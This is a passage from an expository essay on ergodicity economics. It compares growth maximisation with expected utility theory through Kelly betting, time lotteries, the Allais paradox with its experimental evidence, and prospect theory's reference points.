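Peters and Adamou extend the argument to other kinds of dynamics. They assume a person who compares two ways her wealth could evolve and chooses the one that will, with a probability approaching certainty, eventually leave her richer. Since v rises with wealth, the option with the higher v also leaves her with more money. If the rate of change of v is ergodic, she can compare the options using a single number for each. If her utility function is also the same as v, apart from a change of scale or starting point, maximising expected utility and maximising long-run growth lead to the same choices.

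To find suitable functions, Peters and Adamou look for a v that moves in independent random steps with the same distribution at all times. If v also moves without jumps, it has to be Brownian motion with drift, dv = α dt + β dW, where α is its steady rate of growth and β the size of its fluctuations. Now suppose that the dynamics of wealth have the general form

$$dx=a(x)\,dt+b(x)\,dW$$

with an average change a(x) and a fluctuation b(x) that may both depend on wealth. Itô's lemma then gives two requirements:

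$$u'(x)=\frac{\beta}{b(x)},\qquad a(x)=b(x)\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+\frac{b'(x)}{2}\right)$$

The equation on the left determines the shape of the utility function u from the size of the fluctuations alone. If the fluctuations are the same size at every level of wealth, u is a straight line, and if they are proportional to wealth, u is the logarithm. The equation on the right is a condition on the average change, and no suitable u exists unless it holds.

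That condition fails in a fairly ordinary situation. Suppose a worker saves a fixed amount w a year from her wage and keeps her savings in shares, so that dx = (w + μx) dt + σx dW. The fluctuations are proportional to wealth, so u would have to be the logarithm. The right-hand equation then requires the average change to be proportional to wealth too, but it isn't, because she adds w each year regardless of her wealth. If her savings grow large enough, the wage becomes negligible and the logarithm works approximately. For someone with modest savings and a steady job, no exact transformation of this kind exists.

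The calculation also runs in the other direction, from a utility function to a dynamic. If x(u) is the wealth that gives utility u, the corresponding dynamic is

$$dx=\left(\alpha x'(u)+\tfrac12\beta^2x''(u)\right)dt+\beta x'(u)\,dW$$

It exists for any steadily rising utility function whose inverse is smooth enough to differentiate twice. For Cramer's square root, u = √x, the inverse is x = u². Its first derivative is 2u, or 2√x, and its second derivative is 2, so

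$$dx=\left(2\alpha\sqrt{x}+\beta^2\right)dt+2\beta\sqrt{x}\,dW$$

When wealth quadruples under this dynamic, its fluctuations double. They would stay the same size under additive dynamics and quadruple under multiplicative dynamics.

A version with a coin makes the comparison easier. At a wealth of 100, a gain of 50 raises √x by 2.247 and a loss of 40 lowers it by 2.254. Let those two steps in √x repeat, whatever the player's wealth becomes, and set the result beside the two familiar rules:

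| What stays the same each round | Gain or loss at wealth 100 | Gain or loss at wealth 400 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change in x (additive) | +50 or −40 | +50 or −40 | x rises by 5 |
| The change in √x | +50 or −40 | +95 or −85 | √x falls by 0.003 |
| The change in ln x (multiplicative) | +50 or −40 | +200 or −160 | ln x falls by 0.053 |

A growth maximiser with 100 should accept the toss under the additive rule and refuse it under the multiplicative one. She should also refuse it under the square-root rule, though there the growth rate is only slightly negative.

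The mapping has a weakness when the utility function has a lower or upper limit. A random walk can go arbitrarily far up or down, but √x can't fall below zero. Peters and Adamou deal with such limits by counting only the histories that stay within them. This helps less with isoelastic utility when η is above 1, because the function then has an upper limit. At η = 2 it is 1 − 1/x, which never reaches 1 however rich the person becomes. Utility with an upper limit cannot keep rising at a constant average rate, so the long-run claim fails for every gamble that such a person would want to take. Within the isoelastic family, only the logarithm maps all positive amounts of wealth onto the full range of a random walk.

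### What the mapping can predict

Nearly every utility function has a matching dynamic, so the mapping between them rules out very little on its own. In the coin toss with a variable stake, the prediction depends on η. A player with isoelastic utility stakes half of her wealth if η is ½, a quarter if η is 1, and about an eighth if η is 2.

Suppose the rules make the toss multiplicative and everyone knows this beforehand. The growth model then predicts that every player will stake a quarter, and a stake of an eighth would be evidence against it. If the rules change so that the sums at stake are fixed, the model predicts that the same players will switch to maximising expected value. Experimenters have since tested predictions about such rule changes. Expected utility theory with a free η can fit either stake, but a player's η should not change just because the rules of repetition do.

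Outside a laboratory, the dynamic is harder to establish independently of people's behaviour. People can sometimes choose how a gamble is repeated, although Peters and Gell-Mann maintain that they can choose only the gamble itself. A gambler who spends her winnings and starts each week with the same stake makes her dynamics additive, and an investor who reinvests everything makes hers multiplicative. If the theorist has to observe such habits to identify the dynamic, the explanation assumes part of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

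### When the date is uncertain

Sometimes the amount of a payment is certain but its date is not. Economists call this a time lottery, and it breaks the link between growth and expected utility. Suppose someone will receive 100 after either one month or nine months, with equal probability, and enters a new lottery of the same kind whenever a payment arrives. The average wait is five months, so over a long series she receives 100/5 = 20 a month. The expected value of the monthly rate is much higher:

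$$\tfrac12\times\frac{100}{1}+\tfrac12\times\frac{100}{9}\approx55.6$$

The two differ because long waits take up more of her time than short ones, while the expected value gives every wait the same weight.

For additive payments, the usual recipe leaves wealth untransformed, but that doesn't make the averages equal here. Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, prove that no other function of wealth does either. In this example, a function u would have to assign the payment of 100 a value of only 36, since 36 × 5/9 = 20. If the possible dates were four and six months, the average wait would still be five months, but u would have to assign the same payment a value of 96. The required value changes with the dates, but a function of wealth doesn't depend on them. The time-average growth rate still exists, so the growth rule can still rank the options, but the ranking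 can't be expressed as an expected utility of wealth.

The two approaches make different predictions here. A growth maximiser is indifferent between the lottery and a certain payment after five months. According to expected discounted utility theory, in which later rewards count for less, people should prefer the lottery, because a payment that comes early gains more value than one that comes late by the same amount loses.

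The evidence fits neither prediction well. In an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues with 196 students, the share who chose the safer date varied from 37 to 73 per cent between questions. In an earlier study by Onay and Önçüler, whose 55 students received a flat fee whatever they chose, it varied from 9 to 93 per cent. Berman and Kirstein find that people tended to choose the safer date more often when the gap between the expected rate and the time-average rate was larger. They reasonably take this as evidence against expected discounted utility, under which a higher expected rate should have made the lottery more attractive. But people who were indifferent would have no reason to respond to the gap. Berman and Kirstein acknowledge that something outside their model may influence the choices.

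### Kelly's gambler and what Peters added

Growth maximisation is much older than ergodicity economics. Kelly wanted to give a practical meaning to the rate at which a communication channel transmits information. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers hear them. If the wire is perfectly reliable, the gambler can double his money each time by betting everything. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still maximises his expected capital, but he is certain to go broke eventually.

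For bets at even odds, Kelly found that the gambler should stake the probability that the wire is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, he stakes 20 per cent of his capital, which then grows by about 2 per cent per bet. As a base-2 logarithm, the growth rate is 0.029 per bet, which equals the number of bits of information the wire carries about each game.

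Kelly used the logarithm because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", and he was explicit that this had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. If the gambler's wife allowed him one dollar a week to bet and didn't let him reinvest his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should maximise his expected capital instead. The last pages of Kelly's 1956 paper therefore contain both basic results of ergodicity economics, expected value for additive dynamics and the expected logarithm for multiplicative dynamics. Kelly also saw that his rule doesn't settle the right stake if the game stops after a set number of bets, because the stake then depends on how the gambler feels about being broke compared with being rich.

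In 1959 the economist Henry Latané proposed that investors use the same criterion and choose the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return. Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who bet in fixed proportions. In 1961 the mathematician Leo Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed strategies that change with time and with past results, and proved that none beats maximising the expected logarithm in the long run. As the gambler's target gets larger, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it, and a strategy that never comes close to the optimal one falls behind without limit. Breiman credited Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that there is a critical fraction, one half in Peters's toss, above which a gambler's fortune shrinks to nothing even though every bet is in his favour.

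More recent work appears to restrict Kelly's result. Peter Carr and Umberto Cherubini, in *Generalized Compounding and Growth Optimal Portfolios* (2020), consider markets in which trading time runs fast or slow at random. They replace the logarithm with another function, which for one popular model of the random clock is isoelastic utility with η above 1. Cherubini (2026), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, argues that the Kelly stake is too large unless returns are lognormal. In one of his examples, a gambler wins an even-money bet 53 per cent of the time. The Kelly stake is 6 per cent of wealth and the critical fraction is about 12 per cent, but with a fairly irregular clock he puts the critical fraction at about 8 per cent.

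His calculation, however, averages wealth over all possible clocks before measuring growth, and a single gambler lives through only one. Someone who stakes 10 per cent on this bet every time has a long-run growth rate of 0.53 ln 1.1 + 0.47 ln 0.9, or about 0.1 per cent per bet. She slowly gets richer with probability one, although Cherubini's criterion counts her as ruined. The law of large numbers doesn't require returns to be lognormal, so Kelly's answer to the question he asked still holds.

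In a public lecture in 2011, Peters introduced the coin toss that raises wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. He thinks others would eventually have made the same discoveries as his group, and in his 2019 article he calls their contribution modest. He says it was to treat the gap between the two kinds of average as a question about ergodicity, which rules out averaging over people who can't share their winnings and makes it natural to ask about other dynamics. The general recipe for deriving a utility function from a dynamic goes well beyond Kelly's two cases. The larger departure from Kelly is that Peters proposes growth maximisation as a first approximation to how people in general behave, whereas Kelly worked out how much a gambler should bet and assumed that he would do it.

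## Allais's choices and the axioms of expected utility

Kelly's gambler maximises an expected logarithm because his bets repeat. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some function u. Their proof doesn't require the gambles to be repeated or taken by many people. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices between gambles. Neither expected utility, whatever the function u, nor growth maximisation can explain the way many people answer them.

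### Four axioms and a utility function

Write L ≿ M if a person likes gamble L at least as much as gamble M, L ≻ M if she strictly prefers it, and L ∼ M if she is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a gamble in which she plays L with probability p and N otherwise. In their modern form, the axioms are these:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two gambles. | L ≿ M or M ≿ L |
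| Transitivity | Her ranking never runs in a circle. | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as good as one in between. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some p between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers. | L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above 0 |

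(Von Neumann and Morgenstern left independence implicit in their notation, and other economists spelled it out a few years later.)

We can use these axioms to construct a utility function for three prizes: 4,000, 3,000 and nothing. We give the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of winning 4,000 that she likes exactly as much as 3,000 for certain. If that chance is 90 per cent, u(3,000) is 0.9. Suppose we now offer her a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. By independence, she will like the offer just as much if we replace the 3,000 with a 90 per cent chance of 4,000. That gives her a 22.5 per cent chance of 4,000, which she prefers to a 20 per cent chance of 4,000.

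The same replacement works for any gamble. Each prize xᵢ becomes a chance u(xᵢ) of the best prize, and the whole gamble becomes a single chance of the best prize, of size

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

She prefers a larger chance of the best prize to a smaller one, so she ranks gambles by expected utility. The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. Any function a·u + b, where a > 0, gives the same ranking, and no other function of the prizes represents her preferences as expected utilities. Economists say that u is unique up to scale and origin.

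The figure of 0.9 comes only from a trade she is willing to make, and nothing in the argument measures her satisfaction. A concave u therefore describes her choices without implying Bernoulli's view that each extra ducat does her less good.

### The choices

Allais asked his readers to make two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain (A) and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (B). The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million (C) and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million (D). Many people choose A in the first, because they see no reason to risk losing a fortune, and D in the second, because 10 and 11 per cent seem about the same and 500 million is much more than 100 million.

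Let u(0) be the utility of the wealth a person has now and u(100) the utility of that wealth plus 100 million. If she prefers A to B, then

$$u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.89\,u(100)+0.01\,u(0)$$

and taking 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0)$$

If she prefers D to C, then

$$0.10\,u(500)+0.90\,u(0)>0.11\,u(100)+0.89\,u(0)$$

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

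$$0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0)>0.11\,u(100)$$

The two results contradict each other. We assumed nothing about u, not even that more money is better, so changing its shape can't remove the contradiction. The opposite pattern, B and C, leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Economists call the usual pattern the Allais paradox or the common-consequence effect, since the two choices differ only in the amount that both options pay in 89 per cent of cases.

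In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky gave their respondents versions of Allais's choices with smaller prizes. The prizes were hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family lived on about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Share choosing the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 82% |
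| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 17% |
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |

The first two rows repeat Allais's design, with 66 per cent in place of 89. If the percentages are right, at least 65 per cent of the 72 respondents must have switched from the safer to the riskier option, but Kahneman and Tversky reported 61 per cent, which is still a majority. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, found the same inconsistency when they tried to reconstruct the individual answers, and they suspect a rounding or reporting error.

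In the last two rows, dividing both winning probabilities by four reverses the majority's preference. This is the common-ratio effect, which also goes back to Allais. With u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, taking the sure 3,000 requires u(3,000) to be above 0.8, but preferring the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 requires 0.25u(3,000) to be below 0.2, and so u(3,000) to be below 0.8.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the pattern to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to certain outcomes. Prospect theory represents this with uneven decision weights. Certainty can't be the whole explanation, because they found a similar reversal when no outcome was certain. Offered a 90 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 45 per cent chance of 6,000, 86 per cent of respondents chose the 3,000. When the chances fell to 0.2 per cent for 3,000 and 0.1 per cent for 6,000, 73 per cent chose the 6,000. The sure option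 in the classic choices is also the only one that rules out receiving nothing. Stecher and two colleagues (2020) found in experiments that aversion to receiving nothing explained the violations, with little or no evidence of a separate preference for certainty.

### The same algebra for growth

Suppose that the dynamic is fixed and v is its ergodicity transformation. A person with wealth x who faces a gamble with possible changes Δxᵢ expects v to grow at the rate

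$$g=\frac{1}{\Delta t}\sum_i p_i\left[v(x+\Delta x_i)-v(x)\right]$$

If all the gambles take the same time, Δt and v(x) are the same for each, so a growth maximiser ranks them by the mean of v(x + Δxᵢ). This is an expected utility with v in place of u, so it satisfies independence, and she can't prefer both A and D. The algebra is the same even though v comes from the dynamics of wealth and not from her tastes.

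In the choices between 3,000 and 4,000, a growth maximiser with additive dynamics takes the riskier option both times. With multiplicative dynamics, she takes the safer option both times if she has less than about 4,940 pounds and the riskier one both times if she has more, so she doesn't switch at any level of wealth.

For Allais's own sums, the logarithm doesn't even explain the first choice. A growth maximiser with multiplicative dynamics prefers the sure 100 million only if

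$$0.11\ln(x+100)>0.10\ln(x+500)+0.01\ln x$$

where x is her present wealth in millions. This holds only if she owns less than about ten francs, which was roughly three US cents at the time. Anyone richer should take gamble B. Expected utility theory can accommodate the choice of A by raising η. At η = 2, everyone with less than about 13 million francs takes the sure sum, but then she must also choose C. Peters could set aside 100 million francs as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, as he does with Menger's game. It would be harder to say that about a month's income.

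The common pattern could arise if people perceive a different dynamic in each choice. Suppose someone has 4,000 pounds. If she sees the choice with the sure 3,000 as multiplicative, she takes the sure sum. If she sees the other choice as additive, she prefers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, worth 800 on average, to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, worth 750. But both questions involve the same sums, and neither includes information about what happens to wealth afterwards. Swapping the two dynamics would explain the opposite pattern just as well, so a defender would have to specify beforehand which features of a question make it look multiplicative.

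Another of Kahneman and Tversky's questions is harder for this defence to explain. They described a two-stage game in which a player has a 75 per cent chance of leaving with nothing after the first stage. Before the game starts, she must choose whether reaching the second stage will give her 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Overall she is choosing between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, as in the last row of the table. This time 78 per cent of 141 respondents chose the 3,000. On the defender's account, the perceived dynamic must have changed because the experimenters reworded the question. That would be a psychological theory of how people interpret descriptions, which is the kind of theory ergodicity economics was meant to make unnecessary.

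The economist Akhil Rao raises a more general worry in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* If people use different functions for different gambles and must supply the dynamic themselves, as in Allais's questions, the theory needs a further account of how they choose a function, and Rao can't see where that account would come from.

### Axioms for growth maximisers

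Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not determine the shape of u, and an axiomatic version of ergodicity economics would have to. Lawson's *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) attempts this with five axioms. They apply to preferences over wealth processes, which are random paths of wealth through time, instead of single gambles. The first three resemble the standard ones: a complete and transitive ranking, a version of continuity, and independence. The fourth requires that a process be ranked at least as high as another if it always leaves the person at least as rich. The fifth, the ergodicity axiom, requires the person to rank processes by the long-run growth rate of some transformation f of wealth.

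According to Lawson's main theorem, whose proof he only sketches, such a person maximises the expected value of f, and f is the ergodicity transformation of the process. This result depends almost entirely on the fifth axiom. The standard axioms don't include a quantity to be maximised, and the expected utility formula is derived from them. Lawson's fifth axiom is already the growth rule, so somebody who doubts that people maximise growth has no reason to accept it.

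Lawson's axioms also mean something different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms they resemble, because he mixes amounts of wealth instead of probabilities. His mixture of two processes is a portfolio with a share α of the money in one and the rest in the other. Independence then requires that someone who prefers asset A to asset B also prefers A combined with C to B combined with C, even if B is the better hedge because it does well exactly when C does badly.

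His continuity axiom seems to conflict with the growth rule. If three savings accounts pay 3, 2 and 1 per cent a year, the axiom requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be less attractive than the middle one. But if a growth maximiser puts even a thousandth of her money in the 3 per cent account and leaves it there, that part will eventually make up almost all of the total, so the long-run growth rate of the whole is 3 per cent. Under multiplicative dynamics, she therefore prefers every such mixture to the middle account. With additive growth the problem doesn't arise, because the growth rate of a mixture is the weighted average of the two rates.

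Lawson's representation is still an expected value of f, so it can't accommodate Allais's pattern. To allow for individual risk aversion, he suggests that if the dynamics make f isoelastic with parameter γ, a personal factor λ could turn γ into λγ. This would fit more people, but λ is as unobservable as η, and a single λ for each person would still rule out choosing both A and D.

### How often the patterns appear

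Since the 1970s, experimenters have put Allais's choices to thousands of people, with varying results. In the published version of their review, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 81 experimental designs with 8,947 sets of answers. The standard pattern significantly outnumbered its reverse in 38 designs, the reverse was more common in 16, and there was no clear difference in 27. The common-ratio effect appears somewhat more consistently. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found it in 85 of 143 designs and its reverse in 15.

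People violate expected utility much more often when the prizes are large. In a study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller with a representative sample of Dutch adults, 49 per cent gave answers that violate it when the prizes were hypothetical millions. When the top prize was worth about 28 dollars, 26 per cent did so for real money and 21 per cent for hypothetical money. Among students in a laboratory, the rate for small prizes was between 5 and 8 per cent. These lower rates somewhat weaken the case against both expected utility and the growth rule, but a theory of risk attitudes should also work for large sums.

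The direction of the violations depends on how the gamble divides probability between the top prize and nothing. In Allais's design, gamble B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and only one to winning nothing. When experimenters divide the probability more evenly, the reverse pattern is often more common. In one experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, 56 per cent of the participants showed the reverse pattern and 3 per cent the standard one. Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is fragile. This is a problem for theories designed to predict the paradox everywhere, but people still violate independence whichever way they switch.

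A more serious doubt is whether the common-ratio effect comes from preferences at all. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) shows how random errors can produce it. Suppose someone's expected utility is higher for the safer option in both choices, but she sometimes makes mistakes. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so mistakes of the same size will change her second choice more often. If she picks the safer option 80 per cent of the time in the first choice and her errors follow a bell curve, she will pick it about 58 per cent of the time in the second. She then shows the common-ratio pattern a third of the time and its reverse only 12 per cent of the time.

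To avoid this, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people to state amounts instead of choosing. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, the questions would be "What certain sum is as good as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000?" and "What sum, offered with a 25 per cent chance, is as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000?" Under expected utility theory, a person should give the same answer to both. The study found no systematic difference between the answers.

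Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that errors can distort stated amounts too, and that in some models of error the average amounts could be almost anything. They prefer a stricter test of choices, which counts the effect only if most people choose the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. Their reason is that, in most of the models they consider, errors can bring the share choosing the safer option down towards a half but not below it. By this test, the effect appears in 41 per cent of the 143 designs and its reverse in 7 per cent. In the 2024 experiments, each appears in 10 per cent.

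The stricter test can wrongly reject expected utility when a group contains people with different tastes. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs. They always choose it in the first pair, but are so unsure in the second that they choose it only half the time. If everyone else always takes the riskier option, the share choosing the safer one falls from two thirds to one third, although nobody's preferences violate expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that if we allow this much error, almost nothing could refute the theory. In their simulations of people who choose according to prospect theory, a criterion this permissive rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, while their own test rejected it in 9,727.

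Under the permissive criterion, everyone picks the option she really prefers at least half the time. Among expected utility maximisers, the share choosing the safer option can then fall by at most 50 percentage points from one pair to the other. In Kahneman and Tversky's choices between 3,000 and 4,000, the share fell by 45 points, which a very error-prone group of expected utility maximisers could just about have produced. In their choices between 2,400 and 2,500, it fell by 65 points, which is too much for errors of this kind to explain.

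The most recent evidence suggests that experimenters have often tested for the common-ratio and common-consequence effects at unrepresentative probabilities. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues note that about a third of earlier common-ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and about two fifths of common-consequence experiments used Allais's. They asked 2,102 people for valuations across 20 combinations of probabilities. Both effects appeared close to the classic values, but across much of the rest of the range the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was strongly reversed.

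People also liked mixtures. One example has three options: 27 dollars for certain, a 90 per cent chance of 35 dollars, and a 90 per cent chance of 27 dollars combined with a 9 per cent chance of 35. The third is a mixture of the first two, giving the first with probability 90 per cent and the second with probability 10 per cent. Under independence, its value has to lie between theirs, but people often valued such mixtures more highly than either option alone. The usual versions of prospect theory don't fit the overall pattern, and neither does any function v. Individuals differed widely, though, and the most common combination of the three effects accounted for only 15 per cent of observations.

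### Whether people should obey independence

Allais meant his choices mainly as an objection to expected utility as a standard of rationality, so it mattered to him who made them. When he put them to the statistician Leonard Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage chose A and D, although he was one of the theory's leading defenders. Savage later decided that he had made a mistake. To show why, he imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of francs:

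| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12–100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D, so only the first eleven tickets can matter to either choice. For those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Someone who prefers A to B therefore seems to have no reason to prefer D to C. Savage changed his second choice from D to C on these grounds.

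Splitting up the choices in a similar way seems to affect what people choose. In experiments by John Conlisk, which Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko include in their review, 44 per cent of participants who saw the choices in Allais's form showed the standard pattern and 7 per cent showed its reverse. In another group, who saw the choices in three steps, the figures were 11 and 17 per cent. This somewhat supports Savage's view that the standard pattern is partly a mistake about how the choices are related, though more than a quarter of the second group still violated independence.

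Allais replied that the value of a gamble depends on all its possible outcomes together. A person who draws ticket 1 after choosing B knows she gave up a certain fortune. If she had chosen D, she would very likely have won nothing anyway, and Allais noted that one more chance in a hundred of winning nothing has little effect there. She may therefore have good reason to dread ticket 1 more under B than under D, even though it pays nothing in both.

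A defender of the axioms can accept this and describe the outcomes more fully, as "nothing, after giving up a certain 100 million" and "nothing, after a long shot". The two then have different utilities, and choosing A and D no longer conflicts with independence. This defence needs some limit on what may count as part of an outcome, because with enough redescription any choices would satisfy the axiom. A growth maximiser cannot use it, because both outcomes leave her with the same wealth and the growth rule does not take account of what she might have had.

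## Two choices with the same final wealth

A growth maximiser can't treat two outcomes differently if they leave her equally rich. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of questions on which people seem to do exactly that. They asked 70 people to imagine that someone had given them 1,000 Israeli pounds, on top of whatever they owned, and that they now had to choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Another 68 people imagined a gift of 2,000 pounds, followed by a choice between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Here are the answers, with x for a person's wealth before the gift:

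| Gift | Sure option | Gamble | Wealth after the sure option | Wealth after the gamble | Share choosing the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | gain 500 | even chance of gaining 1,000 | x + 1,500 | x + 1,000 or x + 2,000 | 84% |
| 2,000 | lose 500 | even chance of losing 1,000 | x + 1,500 | x + 1,000 or x + 2,000 | 31% |

Anyone who cares only about her final wealth faces the same choice in both rows. Under expected utility theory she takes the sure option both times if her utility function is concave and gambles both times if it is convex. Changing how she weighs probabilities wouldn't make her choose differently between the rows, because the probabilities are the same too.

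For a growth maximiser there is one small complication, which is that her wealth just before the gamble is x + 1,000 in the gain version and x + 2,000 in the loss version. As in Allais's choices, though, the starting value of v is the same for both options within each version, so it drops out. Both times she compares

$$v(x+1{,}500)\quad\text{with}\quad\tfrac12v(x+1{,}000)+\tfrac12v(x+2{,}000)$$

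Peters defines the ergodicity transformation v as a function of wealth, so any single dynamic gives the same answer in both versions of the choice. She is indifferent in both under additive dynamics and takes the sure option in both under multiplicative dynamics.

A defender could again suppose that the two groups perceived different dynamics. The group that gambled would then need a convex v. By Peters and Adamou's formula, the slope of v is large where the fluctuations of wealth are small, so these people would have to believe that their wealth fluctuates less the richer they get. It is hard to see why the word "lose" would make them believe that. Random error might explain some of the common-ratio effect, but it doesn't explain the difference between these groups, because the options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both versions and people should therefore make mistakes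 equally often.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

Prospect theory divides a decision into two stages. In the first, which Kahneman and Tversky call editing, a person simplifies the options. She codes each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually her present position. She may also round numbers, split off a sure part (a gamble that pays 300 or 200 becomes a sure 200 and a chance of 100 more) and drop whatever the options have in common. The gift is common to both options, so she drops it and is left with a choice between gains or between losses.

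In the second stage she evaluates what remains, using decision weights and a value function. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function a formula:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88}, & x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}, & x<0\end{cases}$$

Here x is a change from the reference point, not a level of wealth. The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses, so a second 500 gained or lost matters slightly less than the first. The coefficient of loss aversion, usually written λ (lambda), is 2.25, so a loss has two and a quarter times the weight of an equal gain. Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts.

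With stated probabilities in place of decision weights, the formula gives these values for the pair:

| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 500^0.88 ≈ 237 | ½ × 1,000^0.88 ≈ 218 |
| Losses | −2.25 × 500^0.88 ≈ −534 | −½ × 2.25 × 1,000^0.88 ≈ −491 |

The sure option has the higher value for gains and the gamble has the higher value for losses, as in the experiment. The 1992 decision weights give an even chance less than half the total weight, which strengthens both preferences. The reference point and the curvature are enough to produce this result, and loss aversion plays no part in it. Every outcome in the loss version is a loss or nothing, so 2.25 multiplies both sides and we could replace it with 1 without changing the preference.

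Kahneman and Tversky tested the curvature separately. They offered 68 people either a 25 per cent chance of 6,000 or a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of 4,000 and another 25 per cent chance of 2,000, and 82 per cent chose the second. All the prizes have the same probability, so the decision weight cancels in the 1979 theory, and this choice means that v(4,000) + v(2,000) is more than v(6,000). When the same amounts were losses, 70 per cent of another 64 people preferred the single large one. A logarithm of wealth correctly predicts the majority choice for gains but makes the wrong prediction for losses.

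This explanation needs an extra assumption about where the reference point lies. If the people who imagined a gift of 2,000 had kept their old wealth as the reference point, they would have seen a sure gain of 1,500 against a gain of 1,000 or 2,000, and the same formula would predict that they take the sure gain. The wording makes it natural to treat the gift as already part of one's wealth, but the formula doesn't include the wording. Tversky and Kahneman admit that "no formal theory of framing is available". Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin later proposed that people compare outcomes with what they had recently expected. This limits where the reference point can lie when someone can measure expectations, but it helps little when a choice comes as a surprise.

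### What a logarithm can imitate

Logarithmic utility and the value function share one property, that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. For someone with 1,000, winning 100 raises ln x by 0.095 and losing 100 lowers it by 0.105, which is 1.11 times as much. But under logarithmic utility this ratio depends on the share of wealth at stake. It is 1.01 for a stake of 1 per cent and 1.71 for a stake of 50 per cent, and reaches 2.25 only at about 70 per cent. In prospect theory the ratio is 2.25 whatever the size of the stake.

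The students in the 1992 study stated the smallest gain for which they would accept a bet with even chances of that gain and a given loss. For losses of 25, 50, 100 and 150 dollars, the median answers were 61, 101, 202 and 280 dollars. A growth maximiser with 10,000 dollars would ask for 101 dollars to risk 100 under multiplicative dynamics, and 100 dollars under additive dynamics.

A further comparison shows that the asymmetry arises at the point where gains turn into losses. In one question, the students compared an even gamble between losing 20 dollars and winning 50 with another whose worse outcome was a loss of 50, and said how large the second gamble's better outcome had to be to make the two equally attractive. The median answer was 112 dollars, so they wanted to win 62 dollars more to offset a possible loss that was 30 dollars larger. When Tversky and Kahneman added 70 dollars to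 every amount in the question, so that all the outcomes were gains, an extra 29 dollars was enough. The logarithmic agent with 10,000 dollars wants about 30 dollars extra in both cases. A function of wealth could match the students' answers only if it had a sharp bend at each student's current wealth, and the bend would have to move whenever that wealth changed.

The logarithm is also concave everywhere, so it can't produce risk seeking for losses. In the 1992 experiment, 87 per cent of choices about losses with a probability of at least one half were risk seeking, and 88 per cent of choices about gains in the same probability range were risk averse. Decision weights explain some of this pattern, but even with them, a person whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth would answer both versions of the gift question the same way.

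### A bet to win 110 or lose 100

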